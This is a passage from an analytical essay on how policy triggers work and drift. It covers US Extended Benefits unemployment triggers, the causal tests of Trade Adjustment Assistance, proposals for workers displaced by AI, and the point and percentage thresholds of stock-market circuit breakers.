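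In other states, claims rose with unemployment, as one would expect. Oregon's unemployment rate rose by 0.9 points and its claims by 17.9%, and both also rose in Massachusetts and Virginia. The organization blames the difference on strict rules in some states, and Florida and Arkansas do pay regular benefits for only 12 weeks. But rules that were already strict in 2024 can't by themselves explain a drop in 2025. Part of the cause may be the kind of unemployment. The Associated Press's Rugaber (2026), in *Number of people seeking unemployment aid ticks higher yet still low historically*, described a job market with little hiring and few layoffs. In such a market, more of the unemployed have just started looking for work, and most of them don't qualify for benefits.

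A shorter benefit period permanently lowers the metric. If a state cuts regular benefits from 26 weeks to 12, anyone still jobless in the 13th week is no longer counted. Congdon and Vroman note that a number of states have shortened their regular benefits since the Great Recession. Whether or not legislators considered it, these cuts also made the federal trigger harder to reach, so those states are less likely to have to pay their half of the extra weeks.

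Florida's insured rate was 0.3% in early May 2026. By the New Hampshire calculation, the state's total unemployment rate would have to pass 60% before the main trigger fired. The real threshold would be lower, because mass layoffs hit people who qualify for benefits, so the share of the unemployed who claim rises in a recession. Extended benefits did switch on in Florida in 2020. They are less likely to do so in a milder recession, because the insured rate would have to rise so far from 0.3%.

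No state was on Extended Benefits in the week ending May 9, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026). The highest insured unemployment rates were 2.1%, in New Jersey and Washington. It is very unlikely that any state has started Extended Benefits since. Rugaber reported on November 19 that new claims were averaging under 200,000 a week, low by historical standards, and that national unemployment had fallen to 4.1% in October.

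In most of the country, then, the trigger is probably off for the right reason. States that have adopted the survey trigger had not met it in May either, and that trigger doesn't depend on how the insured rate counts claimants. The doubtful cases are places that rely on the insured rate alone, such as the District of Columbia. Unemployment there rose by 1.4 points during 2025, after large federal layoffs in the region. By May 2026, a third fewer people were claiming regular benefits than a year earlier, and the insured rate was only 1.2%. Many of the people laid off may have found work by then, or they may have run out of benefits. The insured rate would look the same in either case, so someone deciding whether the District needed extra weeks of benefits would have to look at the survey.

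### The case for a tighter trigger

Supporters of the 1981 changes could point to cost, targeting and work incentives, and each argument has something to it.

The savings appeared in the following years' budgets, but Congress later spent part of the money on emergency programs, one set up in 1982 and another in 1991 that cost $28 billion. The Advisory Council estimated, according to the National Employment Law Project, that the 1991 program cost up to 50% more than Extended Benefits would have cost in the same recession with better triggers. If it cost the full 50% more, Extended Benefits would have cost about $19 billion. The council also called the temporary programs "extremely inefficient" because they were badly timed and targeted. Disabling a trigger saves money only if Congress is willing to leave people without help in the next recession, and it usually hasn't been.

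Targeting is a good argument against the national trigger. Recessions are often regional, and the old rule gave extra weeks of benefits to every state once the national rate reached 4.5%, including states with plenty of jobs. But targeting doesn't justify the new count, which ends benefits soonest where the largest share of claimants has been out of work for more than half a year.

People may search less hard for work when benefits last longer. Older research found sizable effects, but studies of the Great Recession mostly found small ones. Congdon and Vroman describe Rothstein's estimate that, without the extensions, unemployment in January 2011 would have been 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points lower than its actual rate of about 9%. Most of that difference came from people whom the extensions kept looking for work instead of giving up. Another study estimated that going from 26 to 99 weeks of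 benefits raised unemployment by 0.3 percentage points or less. Such effects could matter more in a boom, when jobs are easy to find, so they are a reason to end the extensions once a recovery is well under way, but a poor reason to do so when unemployment is 10.9%.

A better argument for the new count, which the committee didn't make, is that the old count included people on extended benefits, so paying those benefits raised the rate that kept them on. Two otherwise identical states might each have 48,000 people on regular benefits and 12,000 who have used theirs up. If extended benefits are already on in one state, the old count gives 6.0% and they stay on. If they are off in the other, the 12,000 receive nothing and aren't counted, so the rate is 4.8% and extended benefits stay off. The new count treats the two states alike, but only because it leaves out the 12,000 in both. The Advisory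 Council preferred to include people who had used up their benefits, which would give 6.0% in both states but require each state to estimate how many of them were still out of work.

### Different rules for starting and stopping

A rise in unemployment is good evidence that a recession has begun, but a recession can stop getting worse long before it is over. The look-back uses the same test to start and stop benefits. Dynan and Elmendorf (2025), in *Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers*, simulated a trigger with separate tests for starting and stopping. Their simulated program pays households in general, so it doesn't directly test Extended Benefits, but it shows how the choice of a stopping rule can affect a program.

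The trigger fires when the national unemployment rate is half a percentage point above its level three months earlier, and payments start two months later. The government pays out 1% of GDP for every percentage point by which unemployment exceeds its level before the recession. Payments continue until the rate falls below 5%, even if it has stopped rising.

Dynan and Elmendorf simulated the last two recessions with this rule in place of the stimulus that Congress passed. They first subtracted the estimated effects of the actual stimulus from the actual economic outcomes. Then they added the automatic payments month by month, with the size of later payments depending on each month's simulated unemployment. In the simulation, a dollar of payments raised output by 83 cents in normal conditions, and a 1% rise in output lowered unemployment by half a percentage point.

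In the Great Recession the payments would have started in July 2008 and lasted until after the middle of 2015. They would have cost $2.8 trillion, compared with $1.3 trillion for what Congress did, and unemployment at the end of 2010 would have been 9.0% instead of 9.5%. In the pandemic the rule would have cost $1.9 trillion, compared with $5.1 trillion for what Congress did. Unemployment at the end of 2021 would have been 5.5% instead of 4.2%, but core inflation (which leaves out food and energy) would have been 3.5% instead of 4.9%.

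These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, as Dynan and Elmendorf acknowledge. If a dollar of stimulus raises output by half as much, unemployment at the end of 2010 would have been 9.7%, slightly above the actual rate, and the payments would have cost even more. The inflation result partly reflects their choice of a supply curve that attributes about half of the excess inflation to the actual stimulus. With a much flatter curve, inflation at the end of 2021 would have been 4.4%, not far below the real figure. The trigger would also have been slower than Congress in 2020, with its first payments in May. In every version, a rule that stops payments at a set level of unemployment would have continued them for years after look-backs had begun to cut off extended benefits in the Great Recession.

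In 2025, Ron Wyden and six other U.S. senators introduced the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act*, which would apply the same idea to Extended Benefits. The benefits would start in a state when its total unemployment rate averaged 5.5% over three months, and in every state if the national rate reached that average. The bill has no look-back. It would provide 13 weeks of benefits at 5.5%, 26 at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5%, so a small change in the data would matter less than it does now. When the benefits ended in a state, people with weeks left could keep drawing them for up to six months. The federal government would pay the whole cost.

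Another national trigger would fire on the same condition as the Sahm rule. It would switch off only once the three-month average unemployment rate had fallen for two months in a row, was below 5.5% and was less than 1.5 percentage points above its level when the trigger fired, so it would stay on if unemployment merely leveled off.

This trigger would have fired in July 2024, probably as a false alarm. The mistake would have cost much less than sending payments to the whole population, because only people who had used up their regular benefits would have received anything. But it would still have paid for extra weeks of benefits in states with strong job markets. Critics made the same complaint about the national trigger that Congress abolished in 1981.

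The bill would also count people on extended benefits in the insured rate again, so, as under the old count, their claims would help keep the rate high enough for the extension to continue. Its wording doesn't appear to cover people on a temporary program like the one in 2020, who made up most of the claimants missing from Minnesota's rate. That omission would matter less with the survey trigger compulsory in every state, because the survey counts unemployed people whether or not any program pays them benefits.

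## Proving that trade caused a job loss

The trigger for Extended Benefits depends on how many people are out of work, whatever the reason. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which dates from 1962, applies only when foreign trade caused the job loss, and an official has to determine that separately for each workplace.

The program was part of a law that let the president negotiate large tariff cuts. President Kennedy argued that the government owed help to "those who suffer as a result of national trade policy". George Meany, head of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, told senators that labor would not support freer trade without the program. Congress wrote Kennedy's reasoning into the eligibility test, and nobody qualified for the first seven years.

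### The 1962 test

Workers, their union or their employer had to petition the Tariff Commission, a federal agency that studied imports. To approve a petition, the commission had to find that tariff cuts the United States had granted in trade agreements were the major cause of a rise in imports, and that those imports were the major cause of the job losses. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (1987), a history written for Congress, the commission approved no petitions until 1969.

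A little arithmetic shows how demanding two links are. Suppose that "major" means more than half, and that causes can be neatly divided into shares (they usually can't). Let $a$ be the share of the rise in imports that came from tariff cuts, and $b$ the share of the job losses that came from imports. The test requires

$$a > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad b > \tfrac{1}{2},$$

while the share of the job losses that came from tariff cuts is $ab$. If $a$ is 45% and $b$ is 100%, tariff cuts caused 45% of the losses and the workers get nothing. If both are 60%, tariff cuts caused only 36% of the losses and the workers qualify. So the test was strict, and it also didn't reliably pick out the people whom trade policy had hurt most.

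In 1969 the commission reinterpreted the rule, whose text had not changed, and began to approve petitions. Between 1970 and March 1975, workers who applied had a 44% chance of approval. The economy may explain part of the change, since the country had a recession in 1970 and its first trade deficits in decades soon after. But the jump from no approvals in seven years to 44% suggests that the commission's original interpretation had kept the trigger from firing.

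By then it had cost the program its main supporters. In 1973 Meany called the aid "burial insurance".

### A looser link and the surge of 1980

The Trade Act of 1974 dropped the link to tariff cuts. Increased imports now only had to have "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, which the law defined as being an important cause but not necessarily more important than any other. The act also moved the decision from the Tariff Commission to the Labor Department. To approve a group of workers, the department had to find that

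1. a significant number or proportion of the workers at the firm had lost their jobs or were about to;
2. the firm's sales or production had fallen in absolute terms; and
3. increased imports of similar or directly competing articles had contributed importantly to both.

The department can check the first two conditions by counting. The third takes judgment, especially when a recession and a rise in imports happen together, as they did in the car industry in 1980. An oil shock had turned buyers away from large American cars, and small Japanese cars were selling well. The department approved more than 90% of the auto workers who petitioned that year, about 592,000 people. Spending on the program rose from about $260 million to $1.6 billion in one year.

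In November 1980 the International Trade Commission, as the Tariff Commission was by then called, looked at the same industry and reached the opposite result. It was considering requests from Ford and the auto workers' union for protection against imports. The 1974 law allowed such protection only if imports were an important cause of the industry's troubles and no less important than any other cause. The commission voted three to two that imports did not meet this standard. The two agencies applied different causal standards to one industry in the same year, which comes close to a controlled test and shows how much the answer depends on the wording.

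The surge damaged the program's reputation, mainly because payments came so late. Surveys found that the first payment arrived on average 14 to 16 months after the layoff, when between 50% and 71% of recipients were already back at work. About two-thirds eventually returned to their old jobs. Much of the delay came from the petition system. Seven months typically passed before anyone filed a petition, and the department then often took five or six months to make a decision that the law required within 60 days.

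### The collapse in approvals

The budget act of August 1981, which also narrowed the trigger for extended unemployment benefits, cut the program's cash payments and delayed them until regular benefits ran out. The causal test that the department applied stayed the same, although *A Brief History of the U.S. Trade Adjustment Assistance Program for Workers* (Guth and Lee, 2017) lists tighter eligibility among that year's changes. Congress voted to require that imports be a "substantial" cause of job losses instead of an important one, but it rescinded the change before it took effect.

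Even so, the share of applying workers that the department approved fell from 81% in fiscal 1980 to 14% in fiscal 1981 and 12% in fiscal 1982. The budget act can't have caused the first drop, because fiscal 1981 was almost over when it passed.

A new administration took office in January 1981 and wanted to cut spending. GAO found that the department had begun rejecting borderline petitions it would once have approved. The department gave special scrutiny to petitions covering 50 or more workers, and for a time an assistant secretary personally reviewed every one.

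In the car industry, the approval rate fell to 22% in 1981. The department attributed this to the many new petitions from car dealers, who sold a service, and from makers of parts that nobody was importing. But the Office of Technology Assessment counted only about 700 dealership workers among the applicants, and found that the department had rejected workers at final assembly plants just as often as those at parts plants. In 1982 the department approved one worker from the plants that made vehicles and car bodies and rejected 4,245.

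Some of the fall in the approval rate was probably legitimate, since the strongest cases may already have gone through in 1980. But under a new labor secretary the rate climbed back to 55% by 1986, again with no change in the causal test. A state agency that calculates an insured unemployment rate of 4.78% can't turn it into 5% by judging the evidence more generously, but the Labor Department could raise or lower its approval rate that way without misreporting any numbers.

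### Evidence from the employer

Laid-off workers seldom know what has happened to their former employer's sales or where its customers now buy. The department therefore got most of its evidence from the employer, through a confidential questionnaire about sales, production and imports. Investigators often also surveyed the firm's main customers to find out whether they had switched to foreign suppliers. Petitioners could ask for a public hearing, but only within ten days of the official notice that an investigation had begun.

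General federal revenue funds the benefits, so the employer has no direct financial reason to hide the role of imports. But it also gains little from answering carefully, and some companies would rather not describe how they moved jobs abroad.

Workers whom the department turned down could appeal to the Court of International Trade, a specialized federal court. The court had to accept the department's factual findings if substantial evidence supported them, but it could send a case back for further investigation. It did this repeatedly in the early 2000s, sometimes with sharp criticism, when investigators had taken a company official's word without checking it. The department then approved the workers in a number of these cases.

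The law covered workers who produced "articles", and the department held that software was an article only if it came on a physical medium such as a disk. This excluded programmers whose code went to customers over the internet, even if programmers abroad had taken over the same work. The court rejected that distinction in a case brought by former employees of Computer Sciences Corporation, and in 2006 the department agreed to treat software as an article regardless of how it was delivered.

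This was a clear case of drift. Congress had written the rule with shoes, steel and cars in mind, and it covered less and less of the American job losses caused by foreign competition. The court's ruling fixed the problem for software but not for call centers or accounting offices. Congress extended the program to service workers in 2009.

### Rules that expire

The 2009 extension had an end date. From February 13, 2011, the law was to apply as if Congress had never passed it. A clause of this kind is a reversion clause, and it makes the narrower rule the default. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Petitions* section trace what followed:

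- The broader rules lapsed in February 2011, and Congress revived most of them in October.
- They lapsed again on January 1, 2014, and Congress revived them in June 2015. It also told the department to reconsider petitions that it had rejected under the narrower rules in between.
- They lapsed for a third time on July 1, 2021, and a year later the authority to approve anyone lapsed too.

Opponents of a change to a law normally have to defeat it before it passes. A reversion clause gives them another chance each time the change comes up for renewal, and they win if Congress does nothing. Both times the program was revived, its supporters had something to offer in return. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and Its Role in U.S. Trade Policy* (2013) recounts that in 2011 Democrats made reviving the program a condition for passing trade agreements with Colombia,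 Panama and South Korea. In 2015 the revival passed alongside new authority for the president to negotiate such agreements. No comparable bargain was available in 2021 or 2022.

(Congress had tried another kind of condition in 1988, when it extended the program to more workers provided that the government first imposed an import fee to pay for them. The preconditions for the fee were never met.)

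The 2021 reversion again excluded most service workers. It also meant that a factory's move abroad qualified its workers by itself only if the factory went to certain countries, mainly those with a US free trade agreement. Under the broader rules, the destination hadn't mattered. Workers whose plant moved to Mexico were covered, but those whose plant moved to China had to show that imports had risen or were likely to rise.

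The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) estimates that more than 40,000 people lost eligibility through the exclusion of services and a related change, and about 23,000 through the rule on relocated production. The program had been approving a little over 100,000 people a year, so the narrower rules would have excluded more than half of them. Approvals actually fell further, by about 77% in fiscal 2022, to 25,099 workers, according to the White House budget office. The department could approve nobody in the last three months of that year, but even allowing for this, the drop was close to 70%. Employers were also laying off few people in 2022, which probably explains some of the difference.

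The table gives approvals under the main versions of the rule. The figures for 1986 to 2002 come from a later congressional handbook chapter, also called *Trade Adjustment Assistance*.

| Period | Causal test | Workers approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 until 1969 | Tariff cuts the major cause of imports, and imports the major cause of layoffs | None |
| 1970 to March 1975 | Same text, read more generously | 53,899 in total |
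| Fiscal 1976–1980 | Imports "contributed importantly" | About 250,000 a year |
| Fiscal 1981–1985 | Same text, read more strictly | About 34,000 a year |
| 1986–2002 | Same text, with some additions in late 2002 | About 105,000 a year |
| 2015 to mid-2021 | Services included, and production moved to any country | Roughly 100,000 a year |
| Fiscal 2022 | Narrower rules for nine months, then no approvals | 25,099 |
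| Since fiscal 2022 | No approvals allowed | None |

These numbers also rise and fall with imports, recessions and the number of people who apply. A few large petitions can distort a single year's figure. Approvals jumped to 245,003 in 2002 partly because seven petitions from Boeing, covering about 30,000 workers, had arrived the year before.

### After the lapse

People kept applying after July 2022. By March 2025 the department had 1,147 petitions that it could not investigate, covering 192,296 workers. The worker count comes from the petitions, many of which would have failed. One concerned 50 workers at Red Lobster restaurants in Georgia, who would have had trouble showing that imports caused their job losses. But the petitions also covered furniture, textile and car-parts plants of the kind the program had served for decades.

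The end date also excluded people whom the department had already approved. Anyone still at work on June 30, 2022, lost the right to benefits, even if a layoff was coming. This affected about 1,925 workers at Electrolux in Tennessee.

In September 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor still had a notice on its website that it could not issue decisions or accept new petitions. The same notice directed petitioners to a fax number because the online filing system had closed in May 2025. The Congressional Budget Office's *Unemployment Compensation and Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2026) projects that spending, all of it for people approved before the lapse, will be $5 million in fiscal 2026 and zero from 2028 on.

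### Europe's change from causes to counts

The European Union set up a similar fund in 2006, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which helps pay for retraining and job-search support after mass layoffs. At first, it also required a finding that major changes in world trade had caused the layoffs. There normally had to be at least 1,000 layoffs within four months at one company and its suppliers, or within a longer period across an industry in one region.

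Few governments applied in the early years. In 2009 the EU lowered the threshold to 500 layoffs and, for a time, accepted the financial crisis as a cause. In 2021 it lowered the threshold to 200 and stopped requiring any particular cause, so layoffs caused by automation or the move away from fossil fuels now count as much as those caused by imports.

Counting dismissals is quicker than proving what caused them, and the result is harder to dispute. But the fund normally requires at least 200 dismissals at a company, whereas three workers were enough for an American petition. The fund is also less automatic than the American program was, because a national government has to apply, and the European Parliament and the member states have to agree to release the money. A government that doesn't want to pay its share of the costs can choose not to apply.

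### The case for a strict causal test

Kennedy made the moral argument for testing whether trade caused a job loss. When the government lowers a tariff, the whole country gains from cheaper goods, but a few people lose their jobs because of a decision made on everyone's behalf. That gives them a claim on the government that people who lost jobs for other reasons don't have. The claim covers only harm the policy caused, so someone has to check what caused each job loss.

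Aid tied to trade can also win votes for trade agreements, and a looser program might not. Loosening the test can also be expensive. In 1980 the looser test let in hundreds of thousands of people whose layoffs were due in good part to the recession, and most of them soon went back to their old jobs.

Critics reply that nobody can measure the harm from a tariff cut well enough to decide who gets paid. According to the Congressional Research Service, economists warned that any solution would be inexact, if not arbitrary. The approval rates of the early 1980s support this criticism. Critics also question whether the program is fair. In 1953 the Randall Commission, which Congress had created to review trade policy, rejected an early version of the program because it helped only people hurt by lower tariffs. The Office of Technology Assessment asked in 1987 whether a worker who loses a job to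 imports needs more help than a neighbor who loses one to automation.

The critics have the stronger case on cost and measurement. The trouble in 1980 was that the department was paying people who had already gone back to work, more than that it had misjudged why they lost their jobs. Congress dealt with that in 1981 by making payments start only after regular unemployment benefits ran out, which required no finding about cause. The political argument supports both sides, since the link to trade deals won the program its renewals but left it with no bill to attach a renewal to once Congress stopped passing such deals. Kennedy's argument about obligation is harder to dismiss. It justifies extra help for people harmed by a policy, but a test that rejects nearly all of them, as the first one did, doesn't meet that obligation.

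### Proposals for workers displaced by AI

Several members of Congress have proposed help for people who lose their jobs to AI, and most of the proposals seem to avoid testing whether AI caused a job loss. Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate, would create a national board to support training in response to the adoption of AI. AI is the reason for the program, which is different from requiring each worker to prove that AI took a particular job. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, described in his *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), would set up a trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities in general. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason".

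The main exception is part of the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced in October. Most of the bill would improve unemployment insurance for everyone, for example by requiring states to offer at least 26 weeks of regular benefits and by lengthening extended benefits when unemployment is high. But it also includes a program of "transition wages". *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) says the program would give people displaced by technological change up to 26 additional weeks of support while they retrain. On that description, somebody would have to decide whether technology caused the job loss.

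Deciding whether AI caused a job loss would probably be harder than deciding whether imports did. Imports go through customs, which records them by product, and investigators could ask a firm's customers whether they had switched to a foreign supplier. No comparable record shows which tasks a company has handed to software. The employer would again be the main witness, and it might say AI caused layoffs it would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning AI.

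In many cases, AI may not clearly replace a worker. An April summary of Senator Mark Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill to collect better data on AI's effects on jobs, described AI as mainly changing jobs so far, not directly eliminating them. If a company uses AI to do the same work with fewer people and doesn't replace those who leave, a jobseeker it would once have hired has no layoff to report to an investigator.

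People who couldn't prove that trade caused their job loss could still get help under the rest of Wyden's bill, including a jobseeker's allowance for people not covered by regular unemployment insurance. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes first.

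## Points and percentages in stock-market circuit breakers

A stock-market circuit breaker depends only on how far share prices have fallen. A computer can check that almost instantly, whereas Labor Department investigators could spend months deciding whether imports had caused people to lose their jobs. On March 16, 2020, the U.S. circuit breaker halted trading nationwide one second after the market opened.

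The rule compares the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, with its value at the previous day's close. If the index falls 7%, trading stops for 15 minutes, and if the fall reaches 13%, trading stops for another 15 minutes. Each of these pauses can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. on, so that the market can close normally at 4 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time of day ends trading for the day.

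The exchanges write the rule and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves it, but a private company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, calculates the index. When the index crosses a threshold, the data services that combine prices from all the exchanges send a halt message. The CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview* (2020) describes how each exchange stops trading when it receives the message and how it reopens.

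Exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the crash of October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost almost 23%. The next day, several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating, amid rumors that clearinghouses, which guarantee completed trades, had failed. A presidential task force concluded that planned halts were better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". A planned halt gives all traders the same pause, and prices can still fall further afterwards.

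### A threshold in points

The first version, from October 1988, set its thresholds in points of the Dow. A fall of 250 points halted trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points halted it for two. If the index closed at $I$ the day before, a threshold of $k$ points is a percentage fall of

$$100 \times \frac{k}{I}.$$

The Dow stood at 2,137 that month, according to *Testimony of Arthur Levitt, Chairman, U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1998). The thresholds were therefore falls of 11.7% and 18.7%. As the Dow rises, the same number of points becomes a smaller percentage, and the trigger gets more sensitive. In a long slump, the trigger would get less sensitive. With the Dow at 1,000, a fall of 250 points would have been 25%.

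The table follows the history in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which made the current rule permanent.

| Date | Thresholds | Percentage fall needed |
|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 and 400 points of the Dow | 12% and 19% |
| July 1996 | Same | 4.5% and 7% |
| January 1997 | 350 and 550 points of the Dow | 5.4% and 8.5% |
| October 27, 1997 | Same | 4.5% and 7.1% |
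| April 1998 | Percentages of the Dow, converted into points every quarter | 10%, 20% and 30% |
| Approved May 2012 | Percentages of the S&P 500, recalculated every day | 7%, 13% and 20% |

In 1988 a group of federal agencies anticipated the drift and recommended checking the thresholds every quarter to keep them near 12% and 20%. The exchanges left the thresholds unchanged for more than eight years, while the Dow more than tripled. The SEC began pressing for higher thresholds in 1995, but in July 1996 the exchanges only shortened the halts. Later that year the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers* reported that a fall of 4.1% would be enough to stop trading.

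The increase to 350 and 550 points in January 1997 only partly restored the percentages of 1988. To match them, the exchanges would have needed almost 800 points for the first halt and more than 1,200 for the second.

On October 27, 1997, worries about a financial crisis in Asia set off heavy selling. The Dow had lost 350 points by 2:36 p.m., and the circuit breaker fired for the first time. Trading resumed half an hour later, but prices fell quickly, and at 3:30 the loss reached the 550-point threshold, which closed the market for the day. If the thresholds had still been the same percentages of the Dow as in 1988, the first halt would have required a loss of about 900 points, far more than the 554 the Dow lost that day.

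The circuit breaker's activation on October 27, 1997, was almost certainly a false alarm. The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a staff report, found that the Dow had fallen by at least 4.54%, its loss at the first halt, on 11 earlier days since 1945. The staff interviewed the most active trading firms, all of which thought the first threshold was too low. None had seen panic selling among its customers, and most described the first halt as harmless but not very useful. The early close caused more trouble, and one firm lost over $1 million because it could not get out of an options position. Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, told senators that the markets had been working efficiently and had not been in danger of breaking down.

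The exchanges switched to percentages on April 15, 1998, less than six months after the halt. Before the change, Levitt had said that thresholds of 10% and 20%, when replayed on the Dow's record since 1915, would have fired only in the crashes of 1929 and 1987. He had also warned that the SEC would consider acting itself if the New York Stock Exchange's board did not approve a substantial increase. The new percentages initially equaled about 900, 1,800 and 2,700 points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*.

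Without the change from points to percentages, trading would now stop often. On November 19, 2026, the Dow lost 1,101 points, which ABC News's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) lists as a fall of 2.2%. That is twice the point drop that closed the market in 1997. The original 250-point threshold would now be a fall of 0.5%. Any threshold in absolute units becomes easier to reach when the underlying quantity keeps growing, as the computing power used to train AI models does.

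### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, the Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and then rebounded within minutes. The circuit breaker did not trigger because the fall was less than 10%.

But a slightly larger fall would not have set off the halt either. In 1998 the exchanges had decided not to apply the 10% halt from 2:30 p.m. on, to avoid another unnecessary early close like the one in 1997. The flash crash happened in the last hour and a half of the trading day, when only a 20% fall would stop trading.

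Much of the damage also did not show up in the index. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms wrote for the SEC, notes that about 14% of securities fell more than 10% from their price at 2:40. Some traded at a penny. A market-wide average cannot pick up a collapse in scattered individual shares, however sensitive the threshold is.

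The exchanges therefore added breakers for single stocks, and later replaced them with price bands that move with the market. According to Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves SRO Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks*, the band is 5% for the most heavily traded shares and 10% for most others. If trading in a share does not return to the band within 15 seconds, it stops for five minutes. The SEC also banned the placeholder quotes at absurd prices that had allowed trades at a penny.

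The exchanges lowered the market-wide thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20%, moved the afternoon cutoff to 3:25 and replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500. The SEC approved the package in May 2012, and the Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC approves new circuit breakers to control market volatility* (2012) gave February 2013 as the planned start. Correcting the miss took more than two years, compared with less than six months for the false alarm. This fits the hypothesis that setters are slower to correct triggers that fail to fire, although the later correction was also a much bigger job.

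Traders agreed in 1997 that a fall of 7% should not have closed the market. A 7% threshold makes more sense now because a false alarm stops trading for 15 minutes instead of the rest of the day, and a threshold should be lower when false alarms do less harm.

### Four halts in March 2020

The new thresholds are measured as falls in the S&P 500 from its previous close. They were first reached at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when they halted trading four times in eight trading days.

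| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The table also shows that a first threshold of 10% on the same index would have stopped trading on at most one of these four days, so at least three of the halts happened only because of the 2012 revision.

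The halts worked well mechanically. All of the more than 9,000 listed shares and funds stopped trading in time, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that went through after the halts had begun.

It is harder to establish whether the halts calmed traders. The MWCB Working Group thought they had, mainly because prices jumped around less after trading resumed. The SEC called this evidence inconclusive, for good reasons. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was hardly any earlier trading to compare with. Prices also normally settle down after the start of the day, with or without a halt. In some shares, the swings grew after trading resumed.

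The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' own industry group, reports in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that returns stabilized and selling pressure eased after the four halts. The halts may not have caused this, because they come at extreme moments by design, and extreme moments tend to be followed by milder ones. The SEC approved the rule because the halts had worked as designed and had done no visible harm, which is a lower standard than showing that they helped.

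### Rushing to sell before a halt

A circuit breaker could also make a crash worse. Suppose the index is down 6% and trading stops at 7%. Someone who needs to sell that day may sell at once for fear of being locked in, while buyers hold back to see what happens after the halt. If enough people do this, they push the fall to 7% when the index might otherwise have steadied. Traders call this the magnet effect.

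The evidence from October 1997 is mixed on whether traders rush to sell as a halt approaches. Shares in the S&P 500 fell by 0.01% a minute in the morning, 0.03% a minute in the hour and a half before the first halt, and 0.10% a minute between the two halts, which looks like a rush. But trading volume did not surge before the first halt, and at 1:59 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of the threshold and then recovered about 70. Several firms that traded by computer model said the approaching halt had not changed their selling, because their models did not account for it.

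Almost all the firms thought the second threshold had pulled prices down, but they could not say whether the cause was the threshold itself or the knowledge that reaching it would end the day's trading. The SEC staff concluded that the second halt may have had a magnet effect, but that one episode was not enough to prove it.

China's circuit breaker took effect in January 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 5%, and closed the market for the day when the index fell 7%. On January 4, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5%, and within minutes of trading resuming it was down 7%. The same thing happened on January 7, and the regulator suspended the rule that night, after four trading days.

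Later that year, an advisory subcommittee to the SEC cited evidence from China that selling had intensified as prices neared the 7% limit. It suggested raising the first American threshold from 7% to 10%.

The MWCB Working Group rejected this after March 2020. On all four days when trading halted at 7%, the S&P 500 kept falling after the halt and turned around at different levels. On March 16 it came within a percentage point of the 13% threshold without reaching it, and on March 11 it stopped falling just past 6%. The only member of the group who had also sat on the subcommittee agreed that there was no longer a case for 10%.

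This is decent evidence about the 13% threshold and weaker evidence about the 7% one. On three of the days, the index had fallen 7% so soon after the opening that there was little time for a rush, and on March 16 there was no time at all. The design had also changed. In 1997 and in China, the second threshold was less than three percentage points beyond the first and closed the market for the day, so traders who had just sat through one halt had good reason to sell before the next. In 2020 the gap was six points, and the second halt would have lasted only 15 minutes. The American rule still closes the market for the day after a 20% fall, and nobody knows how traders would behave as losses approached that level.

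### Quiet in 2025 and 2026

The circuit breaker has not fired since March 2020, despite large one-day falls in the market. After President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, the S&P 500 fell 4.8% on April 3, 2025, and 6.0% the next day. It fell 4.4% on November 5, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026). Compton reported in *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (2026) that technology and chip companies led that fall as investors considered what the Democrats' election victories would mean for data centers.

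Two weeks later the market slid again. By November 19 the index had fallen six days in a row and stood 8.2% below its October record. *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) reported a further drop the next day. Together these figures imply that the index lost about 8.6% in one week and ended almost 12% below its record.

A fall of 8.6% in a day would have stopped trading, but each day's fall is measured from the previous day's close, so smaller losses that add up to the same amount over a week don't trigger a halt. This suits the purpose of a circuit breaker, which is meant for falls so fast that buyers vanish and trading systems jam. When the same loss is spread over five days, investors have four nights to decide what to do. A trigger meant to protect people's savings would need a different metric.

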